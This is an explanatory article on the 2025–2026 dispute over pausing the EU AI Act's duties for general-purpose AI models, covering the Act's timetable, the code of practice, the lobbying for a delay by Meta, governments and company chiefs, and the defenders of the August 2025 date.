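# The dispute over pausing the EU AI Act's general-purpose AI rules, 2025–2026

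## What did the AI Act require of general-purpose AI models, and from when?

In 2025 companies, trade associations and some governments asked the European Union to "stop the clock" on the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Their request included the duties for general-purpose AI models, which were due to apply on 2 August 2025. AI safety organisations, scientists and rights groups argued for keeping the schedule. The duties applied on schedule and became enforceable a year later. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems.

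The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. According to the legislative history at European Sources Online, the European Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council, where member states' governments vote, did so on 21 May. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August. Companies did not have to comply with any of its duties on that day, because each duty binds them only from its application date. The Act has four main application dates, from February 2025 to August 2027. To "stop the clock" is to change one of these dates once the EU has adopted the law.

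### Which models the rules cover

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. The definition in Article 3(63) of the Act requires "significant generality" and excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release, but it sets no numerical threshold. Two weeks before the duties applied, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose training compute because it reflects both the size of a model and the amount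 of training data, growing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. A model with one billion parameters and a large training set typically needs about 10^23 operations.

The training-compute threshold is only a guide. The rules don't cover a model that only transcribes speech, even if its training used 10^24 operations, because it does one narrow task. A smaller model is still covered if it is unusually versatile.

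The Act itself sets a further threshold at 10^25 operations, a hundred times higher. Above it, the law presumes that a model has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models and classes it as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. A systemic risk is one that is specific to such capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread at scale to products built on the model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A provider may argue that its model does not belong in the class, but the stricter duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept the argument that a provider's safeguards have already dealt with the risk. In its view, such a model still poses the risk, and the safeguards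 count towards meeting the duty to reduce it.

The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it is based in Europe or charges for the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, and even then it has to document only what it changed. A European software company that builds on another developer's model will therefore seldom have any duties under this part of the Act, which limits how much relief a delay could have given such companies.

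### What providers owe

The list of duties for every provider is short. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, there are four:

- The provider writes technical documentation on the model and keeps it current. The file covers training, testing and the results of evaluations, and also such matters as the model's architecture and energy consumption. It goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, when the AI Office requests it.
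- The provider gives a separate set of documents to the firms that want to build the model into their own systems. These firms need to know what the model can and cannot do, partly because they may have duties of their own under the Act. The provider may protect its trade secrets.
- The provider adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under that law a rightsholder can reserve its works against text and data mining, and the provider has to detect such reservations and respect them.
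- The provider publishes a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Only the summary has to be public. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters and architecture public, are exempt from both kinds of documentation but still need the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, unless the open-source exemption applies.

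Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. AI safety organisations cared about these duties most. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, providers must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and tampering.

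A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute will cross the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Because companies allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The provider must also keep assessing the model's risks for as long as it is in use.

The rules for general-purpose models are separate from the Act's high-risk rules, although a call to pause "the AI Act" could mean either or both. The high-risk rules cover AI systems in particular uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives as examples software that sorts CVs for recruiters, credit scoring that decides who can obtain a loan, the scoring of exams, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. These systems must meet requirements on data governance, documentation, human oversight and robustness.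 If a firm builds a CV-sorting tool on a large language model, the model's developer owes the duties in Article 53, however the model is later used. The firm owes the high-risk duties for its tool and needs the developer's documentation to fulfil them. The Act set different dates for the two sets of rules. It also assigned them different supervisors, with the Commission alone enforcing the duties for models and national authorities supervising most high-risk systems.

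### The code of practice and harmonised standards

Much of Articles 53 and 55 specifies a result but not how to achieve it. The Act offers providers several ways to establish what would satisfy the Commission, such as what counts as "adequate" cybersecurity.

The strongest way for a provider to show compliance is to follow a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. This gives the provider a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities must treat it as having met the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Until such a standard exists, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, describes the code as a "non-binding document" that offers guidance on carrying out the duties. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission that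 it complies by "alternative adequate means".

A code of practice has less legal force than a standard. According to Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and bring no presumption of conformity. A company that signs the code does not get immunity, but it does get a recognised way to argue that it complies and a more predictable relationship with the AI Office.

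Under the original Article 56(6), as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, the Commission "may" approve a code through an implementing act, a type of secondary legislation, and so give it general validity across the Union. This approval was optional, and providers could rely on a code without it. An April 2025 post on Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, argued instead that the code would take effect only if the Commission approved it this way. The 2026 amendment removed the option as unnecessary and confirmed that it is enough for the Commission to assess a code as adequate. The post argued more convincingly that the code is meant to clarify the Act's duties and may not redefine them. A company that refuses to sign therefore has the same duties as one that signs.

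The duties could legally bind providers while the code was unfinished and no standard existed. Article 113 ties them to a calendar date and mentions neither document, and the rule on alternative means covers providers who have no code or standard to follow. Lawmakers also foresaw that the code might be late. Article 56(9), in the copy of the Act kept by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code and let the Commission lay down common rules of its own if the code was not finished by 2 August, without changing the date on which the duties applied.

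The code was late. The Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties applied, as the law firm King & Spalding noted in *No 'Stop the Clock' For the EU AI Act* (2025). Companies could reasonably complain that it was harder to prepare while the guidance was still in draft, but the delay gave them no legal argument that the duties had not yet begun.

### The original timetable

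Article 113 sets the dates when each part of the Act applies (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* page gives the 2024 wording). Article 111 gives extra time for models and systems that were already on the market, and its third paragraph covers general-purpose AI models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 111*).

| Date | What began to apply under the Act as adopted in 2024 | Effect on general-purpose AI models |
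|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the bans on certain AI practices (Chapters I and II) | No duties specific to these models |
| 2 August 2025 | The chapter on general-purpose AI models (Chapter V); governance; penalties, except Article 101; the section on authorities and bodies that certify high-risk systems; confidentiality | Duties bind the providers of models released from this day on |
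| 2 August 2026 | The rest of the Act, including most high-risk rules and Article 101 | The Commission can investigate and fine |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for AI in products under EU product-safety law (Article 6(1)) | Duties bind the providers of models released before 2 August 2025 |

The duties on providers of general-purpose AI models applied from August 2025, but the lawmakers held back Article 101, which allows the Commission to fine those providers, for a year. The Commission's powers to investigate them also had to wait until August 2026, the Act's general application date, because they belong to Chapter IX, which is not on the August 2025 list. In effect, the Act already gave providers a year's grace from penalties before anyone asked for a pause.

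The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the line of Article 113 that covers general-purpose AI models, as a comparison with the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page confirms. It also kept the 2027 date for older models.

Three hypothetical general-purpose AI models illustrate how the dates work. The provider of each model released it in the EU in the month given.

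The provider of a model released in June 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gains its powers in August 2026, but it cannot fine the provider for breaching these duties until they take effect for the model a year later. The same dates apply to every model that was on the European market on 1 August 2025. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) likewise reported that enforcement would begin after one year for new models and after two for existing ones.

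The provider of a model released in September 2025 must comply with the duties from the day of release, but the Commission cannot fine it for breaches until 2 August 2026. The Commission also promised that if providers that had signed the code had not carried out all their commitments in the first year, the AI Office would assume good faith and help them. Because a provider must keep its documentation up to date, one that still has none on 2 August 2026 is in breach on that day. It is unclear from the dates alone whether the Commission could also penalise it for the previous eleven months.

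For a model released in September 2026, the duties apply from the day of release, and the provider can be fined from that day. If it is a model with systemic risk, the duty to notify the Commission arises earlier, perhaps before training begins.

A model's deadline depends on when it was first released in the EU. A model released in the United States in June 2025 but in Europe only in September would follow the timetable for September releases. The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, including later versions. On that reading, a provider could presumably go on improving a model released in the EU in June 2025 through 2026 and keep the 2027 deadline, until it trained a successor from scratch.

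A pause in the summer of 2025 would first have affected new models, such as one released in September 2025. It would have lifted duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. It would not have affected models already in use unless it also moved the enforcement date or the 2027 deadline.

### How the EU stops a clock

Article 113 sets the AI Act's application dates, and only another law can change them. The Commission can amend some details of the Act by itself through delegated acts, including the 10^25 threshold and the annexes that list what the documentation must contain. Article 97 lists these powers, which do not include changing the application dates. The Commission could therefore refuse a pause in 2025 by not proposing legislation, but it could not grant one by itself.

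A stop-the-clock amendment goes through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes it, and the Parliament and the Council must both approve the same text. After their presidents sign it and it is published in the Official Journal, it enters into force on the date it specifies. Until then, the original dates apply. If the amendment takes effect after the application date, companies will already be under the duty, and the amendment can only lift it.

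Those who wanted a pause could point to the EU's delay of two corporate sustainability laws in spring 2025. One makes companies report on social and environmental matters, and the other makes large companies look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains and act on them. The Commission proposed the delay on 26 February 2025, according to *'Stop the Clock' initiative of Omnibus 1* (2025) by DRSC, Germany's accounting standards committee. The Parliament adopted its position on 3 April, the Council decided on 14 April, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/794* (2025) appeared in the Official Journal on 16 April. National Law Review's *EU Sustainability Omnibus* (2025) called the 49 days from proposal to publication a record.

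Large companies due to report for the first time on the 2025 financial year would instead start with 2027, and listed small and medium-sized companies would start with 2028 instead of 2026. The largest companies, which had already begun reporting, got no delay. The first group of companies covered by the supply-chain law got an extra year.

The postponement moved quickly because the Commission had separated the new dates from its proposals to change the substance of the laws, so the Parliament and the Council could vote on the dates at once and argue about the content later. They also saved time by treating the matter as urgent and waiving the eight weeks that national parliaments normally have to examine a draft.

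The delay to the EU's sustainability laws showed that the EU could postpone legal requirements in seven weeks if its institutions agreed, but it was a weaker precedent for whether the AI Act should be delayed. The main reason for that delay was that the Commission was simplifying the sustainability laws at the same time, and companies would otherwise have spent money preparing for requirements that might soon change. That reason applies to the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models only if the EU also intends to rewrite them.

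Even at the record pace, the Commission would have had to propose a law by mid-June 2025 to halt the duties before they began to apply on 2 August. It proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, more than three months after that date. The bill combined the new high-risk dates with many substantive changes, and it took eight months to become law. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council decided on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied.

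## Who asked for a pause in 2025, and what did they ask for?

Companies and governments called for a pause from May 2025 onwards. The last large appeal came on 3 July, a day before the Commission publicly refused. Most wanted to delay the whole AI Act, including both the duties for general-purpose AI models and the high-risk rules. They disagreed about when the delay should end. Some wanted the rules to wait until the missing guidance was ready, which for general-purpose models happened within weeks. Others wanted a two-year delay regardless of the guidance, because they also hoped to change the law.

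### Meta's papers

Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama language models, made its request in a two-page paper for German politicians, *Why Europe needs to "Stop the Clock" and rethink the AI Act*. The paper is public because Meta's German subsidiary filed it in the federal parliament's lobby register. According to the register (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), Meta sent the paper to the digital ministry on 19 May 2025, to members of parliament on 23 May and to the economy ministry on 13 June.

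Meta asked the Commission for a pause of at least two years. It objected mainly to the duties for general-purpose AI models. Meta argued that the AI Act began as a law on risky uses of AI, and that lawmakers abandoned that approach when they added rules for the underlying technology. It said they added those rules without scientific evidence of new risks and before experts had agreed internationally on how to define or measure them.

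Meta also criticised the code of practice, which was late and, in its view, went further than the Act. But it attributed the code's problems to faults in the law that a better draft of the code could not fix. The pause Meta had in mind would therefore have continued after the code appeared, until it was "crystal clear" whether and how regulation served the EU's competitiveness. Unlike the completion of a code or a standard, this condition is not something anyone can check.

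In a paper it registered in September 2025, after the duties for new models had begun to apply, Meta argued that it was "not too late" to stop the clock. On 14 October, in a submission to the Commission's consultation on simplifying digital laws, Meta (2025) asked the EU to pause the whole Act and use the time to remove the rules for general-purpose models.

In the October submission, Meta made its technical case against the threshold of 10^25 operations. It argued that developers cannot count operations precisely, because a training run may use several types of chip and several levels of numerical precision. The Commission's own guidelines allow a 30% margin of error. Meta estimated that the equipment to log the figures could cost millions of euros for a single advanced model. It also argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk, citing efficient models such as DeepSeek's R1, which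 reportedly reasons about as well as larger rivals at a fraction of the training cost.

These objections to the threshold are reasonable, but the Commission can change it by delegated act without a pause. Meta replied that the Act's basic fault is regulating models as well as the products built on them, when the risk arises in the products, and that no delegated act could fix this. If Meta is right, the duties should not apply after two years either, so its argument is for repeal, with a pause as the first step.

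### Governments in June

Poland, which held the rotating presidency of the Council in the first half of 2025, put the idea on the ministers' agenda. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table*, reported for MLex, a regulatory news service, that Poland had proposed delaying the Act where technical standards were missing. The Polish paper itself, the Council of the European Union's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), is more tentative. It summarises stakeholders' suggestions, some of them made at an April roundtable with thirteen industry bodies such as Business Europe and Digital Europe. One row in a long table suggests reusing the "stop-the-clock" mechanism from the sustainability laws when "compliance tools like standards" are not available. It gives the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act,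 which covers the security of digital products, as examples, but does not mention general-purpose AI models. Poland offered the whole list "for further analysis".

Poland went further when the ministers met on 6 June. Its state secretary for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, promoted the mechanism for parts of the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the ministers that the EU should not rule out postponing some parts if standards and guidelines were late.

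Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that the other governments were divided. The Czech deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalirek, wanted to postpone by two years everything in the Act that did not yet apply. Spain's digital minister, Oscar López Águeda, supported simpler rules but not deregulation, and said that the task was "synchronizing our clocks" and not stopping any. Although some wanted a pause to give companies certainty, Virkkunen complained that talk of a delay had already made companies less willing to engage with the process.

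Five days later Standerski explained what Poland wanted, in an interview that Bertuzzi reported in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* (2025). He opposed an unconditional pause and wanted the rules delayed only where the tools for complying with them were missing. This included the duties for general-purpose AI models if the code was not ready in time. He also acknowledged that the timing was difficult, because those duties would apply in August and the Commission did not expect to propose legislation until the last quarter of the year.

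To get around this, Standerski suggested an informal agreement in which the Commission would promise not to take member states to court for failing to implement the rules. This probably would not have helped model developers, because their own obligations would have stayed the same.

He was more persuasive on the choice between a fixed delay and a conditional one. Some people feared that enforcement would never start if it depended on a condition. Others feared that a fixed delay of, say, six months would leave everyone in the same position as before. Companies help write the technical standards, so tying the delay to the standards could also reward them for working slowly, a risk mentioned in Bertuzzi's report. None of the later industry appeals addressed this problem.

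Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, was the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He told the Swedish parliament that the Act was an example of confusing EU regulation because it was to take effect without common standards (quoted in Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?*). He then raised the matter at the European Council, the meeting of EU heads of state and government, on 26 and 27 June. His minister Jessica Rosencrantz gave parliament a milder account afterward, saying that he had raised the AI rules and the need to have common standards in place, according to the transcript in Riksdagen's *Uppteckningar vid EU-nämndens sammanträden* (2025). MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025) later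 revealed that Kristersson had written to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, in July asking for a grace period.

Kristersson's complaint fits the high-risk rules better than the general-purpose model duties that were about to apply. Companies covered by the high-risk rules were waiting for harmonised standards, but most of those rules were still more than a year away. Developers of general-purpose models were waiting for the code of practice. Virkkunen's timetable also fits the high-risk rules better. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that by late June she was promising a decision on postponement by the end of August, which would have been too late to stop duties that applied from 2 August.

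There is less evidence of pressure from the US government. In *Don't abandon our values*, an opinion piece opposing a pause, Zenner and Hallensleben listed "direct requests from the U.S. government" among the reasons the Commission was reportedly considering one. Kai Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and was well placed to hear of such requests, but the remark doesn't show which rules Washington wanted delayed or for how long. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, was more explicit. On the day of the ministers' meeting, Helzer and Torres (2025) declared its "strong" support for a delay and called the Act's language too broad and its obligations unclear.

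### The appeals of late June and early July

CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, made the technology industry's main public call for a pause. Its members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, according to InnovationAus' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act*. On 5 June, it told the Commission that companies needed more time to prepare for the August deadline. On 26 June, as the European Council met, it urged the leaders to postpone the Act until "all missing elements" were in place. It singled out the rules for general-purpose AI models as urgent and did not say how long the pause should last. It also asked for "a fair compliance window", so the delay would have had to last for some time after the guidance appeared.

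Kristersson's stand inspired the next appeal. Within days, Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish healthcare company Kry, drafted a letter and found close to 30 supporters, as Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) reported on 30 June. They included the investor Harry Stebbings, Steffen Tjerrild of the video company Synthesia, and Anton Osika of Lovable, whose software writes apps on request. They wanted to pause the Act until it was legally clear, and cited the delay to the code of practice, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025). They called the existing plan a "rushed ticking time bomb" and denied wanting "delay for delay's sake".

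The best-known appeal followed on 3 July from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of European companies led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst and launched at the Paris AI summit in February. The signatories asked von der Leyen and three other commissioners for a two-year "clock-stop" covering both the high-risk obligations due in August 2026 and the rules for general-purpose AI models due in August 2025. They noted that the code for general-purpose models had still not appeared. They said two years would allow "reasonable implementation by companies" and "further simplification of the new rules". They did not offer to end the pause early if the guidance was ready.

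Press reports gave different numbers of signatories. SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025) repeated the Financial Times' figure of 44 chief executives, Techzine's *46 European CEOs want two-year pause for EU AI Act* gave 46, and Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act* gave 49. The counts probably differ mainly because the list grew. An early version in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* has 50 entries, four of which are associations or the initiative itself. The initiative's own site now lists 58. The eight additions include the aerospace industry's association ASD, the Dutch Startup Association and the image companies Freepik and Photoroom.

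Alphabet and Meta did not sign the letter. TechDefused's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act* named both among the companies behind it, but neither is on the early or current list of signatories. The outlet may have confused the letter with CCIA Europe's call a week earlier. Siemens Energy signed, but its former parent Siemens did not. The only large AI model developers on the list are European, most prominently Mistral. In its September paper, Meta cited the letter's signatories, "over 46 industry leaders", as evidence that industry wanted a moratorium.

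All three appeals came after mid-June, too late for a new law to stop the duties for general-purpose AI models before they took effect. Lawmakers still had a year to change the dates for the high-risk rules.

### The demands compared

| Who asked | Rules to delay | For how long | Condition or purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, May 2025 | The whole Act, with general-purpose AI models as the main complaint | At least two years | Until it is clear whether and how regulation serves competitiveness | Deutscher Bundestag |
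| Poland, June | High-risk rules, and general-purpose AI rules if the code is late | No fixed period | Until standards and the code are ready | Bertuzzi |
| Czechia, June | Everything not yet in application, so both | Two years | More time for companies to prepare | Andrews |
| Sweden, June | The Act, without distinguishing the two sets | No period reported | Common standards are missing | Biometric Update |
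| CCIA Europe, 26 June | The Act, expressly including general-purpose AI models | No fixed period | Until all missing elements are in place, with time to comply | CCIA Europe |
| Founders and investors, 30 June | The Act, with the late code as a main complaint | No fixed period | Until there is legal clarity | MLex |
| EU AI Champions Initiative, 3 July | Both, expressly | Two years | Time to implement and to simplify | EU AI Champions Initiative |

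No one listed in the table asked to delay only the duties for general-purpose AI models. Poland came closest to separating the two sets of rules, since its test could have delayed one without the other.

### The case for a pause

The campaigners' best argument was that developers had too little time to prepare. From 2 August 2025, the developer of a new model with systemic risk had to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, but at the start of July the final version of the document explaining what the Commission considered sufficient was still unavailable. The developer could work from the drafts, or design its own programme and defend it as an alternative adequate means of compliance. If it started in the spring, it might have to redo the work in the summer, but waiting for the final text left only three weeks. A large company could absorb the cost of repeating the work more easily than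 a small one.

This is a good reason for a short pause to wait for the code and then allow some months to adapt to it, which is roughly what CCIA Europe requested. It can't justify a two-year pause for general-purpose AI models, because the code arrived a week after the Champions' letter. The Act's first year without fines had already made the problem less serious. But a company that missed the August date with a new model would still have been breaking the law, and its customers and investors might have cared even if the Commission could not yet act.

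The second argument was that the AI Act overlaps with other laws and that the resulting confusion deters investment. The Champions' letter gives no example of this, but the Council of the European Union paper gives several. A company that uses an algorithm to assign tasks to workers, for instance, must assess it every two years under the EU's directive on platform work and, according to the paper, every year under the AI Act. The EU's data protection law tells companies to collect as little personal data as possible, while training an AI model takes a lot of data. Such overlaps do burden companies, but the first example concerns the use of AI at work, not the duties of model developers. A pause would also only postpone an overlap, which the EU could remove only by amending one of the laws.

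The evidence that the Act was driving investment away was weak. Meta reported in its papers that only 20% of European founders expected the Act to help their business, but that figure measures opinion. It also reported that 14% of European enterprises used AI, though this low use cannot be an effect of duties that had not yet begun. Meta's third figure was that more than 70 listed companies had named the Act as a risk in filings to the American securities regulator, but companies list many risks in their filings to protect themselves from lawsuits. In Sifted's report, Julia Elf, Schildt's partner in a new company, predicted that start-ups might leave and that investors might avoid Europe. She may have been right, but her forecast did not show that either was already happening.

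Only the need for time to simplify the rules could support a delay as long as two years. The Commission had announced a review of its digital laws for late 2025, so the campaigners could use the reasoning behind the sustainability delay. Meta did this most clearly in its September paper, and added that companies would need time after the review to adjust to the new rules.

The argument for postponing rules so that the EU could simplify them was strong for the high-risk rules, because the Commission was seriously considering changes to them. For general-purpose AI models, it depended on a revision that was mostly the companies' hope. MLex understood that the Commission's internal discussions in June had considered a delay only for the high-risk rules. Companies making this argument about the model duties therefore had to persuade the Commission that those duties needed rewriting, and of these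 campaigners only Meta said publicly how they should be rewritten.

### Who stood to gain

The signatories had different interests, although their appeals looked like the view of a united European industry. Few of them would have had to comply with the rules for general-purpose AI models. Mistral would have, because it develops large language models. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and ElevenLabs, which makes speech models, might have too. The August 2025 date directly affected these companies, at least for models they had not yet released.

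Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Philips mainly use AI in their products and operations. The high-risk rules mattered most to them, especially to Philips, which makes medical devices. The model duties could leave them with less choice if developers were discouraged from releasing models in Europe, but those duties would also require developers to give their business customers documentation. The letter asked to postpone both sets of rules without mentioning that this would delay the documentation by two years.

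The start-ups in Schildt's letter based their case on being small. Elf expected the larger companies to be "fine", because they could afford lawyers and compliance staff, and thought the Act would concentrate the market in their hands. Yet the association that represents Alphabet, Meta and Apple was asking for the same pause. Many start-ups build on another company's model, so the duties for general-purpose AI models would seldom have applied to them, but they would certainly have applied to the largest developers. Alexandru Voica, Synthesia's head of policy, worried instead that each member state would interpret and enforce the rules in its own way. That was a fair concern about the high-risk rules, but not about the general-purpose model duties, which only the Commission enforces.

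Investors had money in companies on all sides of these questions. General Catalyst led the Champions Initiative, and partners at Stebbings' firm 20VC and the fund Visionaries Club signed the 30 June letter. Investors had little reason to separate one set of rules from the other, because they were concerned with the total cost and risk of backing a European company. A call to pause the entire Act suited them better than it suited an industrial user that needed better information from its suppliers, or a developer such as Meta that wanted the model rules permanently removed.

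## Who argued for keeping the schedule, and on what grounds?

Two groups opposed the campaign for a pause in the summer of 2025. AI safety organisations and scientists wanted the duties for the most capable general-purpose AI models to take effect, because they feared large-scale harm from those models. Digital rights and consumer groups wanted to protect the whole AI Act and saw a delay as part of a wider retreat from fundamental rights.

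Not every document from these groups defended the schedule. The best-known one, a 25 June letter from Nobel laureates and other experts, dealt with the code of practice. On 9 July rights groups argued explicitly against a delay, as did two policy experts on 10 July. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had already ruled out both a pause and a grace period on 4 July.

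### The case for keeping the August date

In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk (2025) gave the fullest defence of the 2 August date. Laura Caroli had been a policy adviser in the European Parliament and then a fellow at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Risto Uuk leads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI and took part in drafting the code. Their article urged the Commission to stand by its refusal of a pause, which Uuk had reported two days earlier in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*.

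Caroli and Uuk were answering the EU AI Champions' letter and the founders' letter of 30 June. The founders had complained that companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist "in workable form". Caroli and Uuk replied that the rules did exist, in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, and that the code of practice was only a voluntary aid to complying with them.

They were right about the law, but the founders' complaint was also practical, since developers were waiting to learn from the code how much testing would be enough. Caroli and Uuk answered this better by saying that the code was finished. The drafters had presented an overview of the final text to participants, including model developers, on 3 July, the day of the Champions' letter. They had also held workshops only for model providers to discuss whether the measures were feasible, so the developers who attended had a good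 idea of what was coming. A company outside the process had to wait until 10 July, when the Commission released the code a few hours after the article appeared.

Caroli and Uuk added that companies had known the date since the EU published the Act. They placed publication in June 2024, but it was in July, which still gave companies more than a year's notice. That was enough time to start on the technical documentation or a copyright policy, because the Act describes what these must cover. The notice helped less with safety evaluations, because a company could know the deadline without knowing what the Commission would accept.

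Caroli and Uuk also expected enforcement to start gently. The Commission had caused some confusion by talking about "implementing" the code only at the end of 2025. Regnier told Euronews that the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, was discussing this timing (Kroet, 2025, *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*). Caroli and Uuk took the Commission's wording to mean that companies that signed the code would have time to put it into practice. Companies that did not sign would have to explain to the regulator how they complied, and the regulator would talk to them before opening an investigation.

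This reading made the schedule easier to defend, but it also brought Caroli and Uuk closer to their opponents' position. CCIA Europe wanted companies to have some time to comply after the guidance appeared, and under this reading signatories would get it. But the law would already bind them during that time, and a company that was late would have only the AI Office's goodwill to protect it.

Caroli and Uuk pointed out that only a handful of companies develop models with systemic risk and so face the strictest duties. Many of these companies already followed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that developers made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. They had published safety frameworks, which describe how they test for and respond to dangerous capabilities, before the Paris summit in February 2025. At that summit the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers,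 acknowledged that the code largely matched the industry's best practices.

The Forum's remark carries some weight because its members had an interest in describing the code as onerous. But the Forum made it in February, about an earlier draft. A company may also reasonably object to a legal duty to do what it already does, because it would lose the freedom to change a voluntary framework whenever it likes, and people who worry about safety want the duty for the same reason.

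The argument from existing practice also covers only some of the duties. Caroli and Uuk acknowledged that the published frameworks were weaker on transparency and copyright, the duties Article 53 places on every provider. They thought any provider could meet these duties and that companies merely lacked the will, but they offered no evidence about smaller developers, whose main concern was this part of the Act.

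Finally, they argued that a delay would reduce legal certainty, discourage investment and penalise companies that had prepared in good faith. A developer that had hired staff and written its documentation by August would have paid for work that its competitors could put off for two years, and it might decide to wait next time. This is a sensible point about incentives, although the article includes no example of such a company. Caroli and Uuk also cited surveys in which large majorities in France, Germany and Spain wanted the Commission to proceed as planned.

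Their attack on Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, was less convincing. They found it odd that he signed the Champions' letter three months after saying that regulation was not Europe's problem. Mensch had argued that the fragmented European market and the slow adoption of AI mattered more, which is consistent with wanting two more years to comply.

Caroli and Uuk did not make a separate case for keeping the high-risk rules on schedule, although the Champions wanted to delay those too. Most of their reasoning would not have applied to those rules, because the harmonised standards for high-risk systems were not finished and the rules affect far more than a handful of companies. Caroli and Uuk also accepted that the Commission would go on simplifying the Act. All of their main points were compatible with postponing the high-risk rules, which the EU agreed to do a year later.

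### The experts' letter of 25 June

The letter of 25 June to Ursula von der Leyen had more than 40 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the economist Daron Acemoglu, also a Nobel laureate, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*, from a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy, gives the fullest account of what they wanted:

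- Outside experts should have to test models with systemic risk, so that commercial pressure to release a model quickly does not affect the results.
- The code should have a procedure for regular updates, and another for emergency changes if a large-scale threat is imminent.
- The AI Office should have 200 staff, and its safety unit 100, to match the team that enforces the EU's law on online platforms.

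None of these requests concerns the application date. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group that signed the letter, presented it in *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* as a defence of the code against lobbying. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation whose president, Catelijne Muller, signed the letter, did the same in its *Open Letter*. CAIDP, ALLAI and CADE reported no request to keep the August date and named no organiser.

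The signatories could have discussed a pause, since the public debate about one was already weeks old. They probably wanted the duties to start in August, because a code for complying with suspended duties would have been of little use. ALLAI also warned that lobbyists might "derail" the code, not just weaken it. Still, the letter is evidence that Hinton, Acemoglu and Russell supported a strong code, but it is not a statement against the pause.

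The signatories were mainly concerned that large developers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing", as CAIDP quoted it. They also argued that most of the code's obligations would fall on five to fifteen companies and overlap with what the industry already did. These claims are compatible if developers know how to test their models as the code requires but have started to do less of it because they are in a hurry. If so, the signatories had a stronger case for binding rules than Caroli and Uuk, who treated the voluntary commitments mainly as proof that the rules would cost little.

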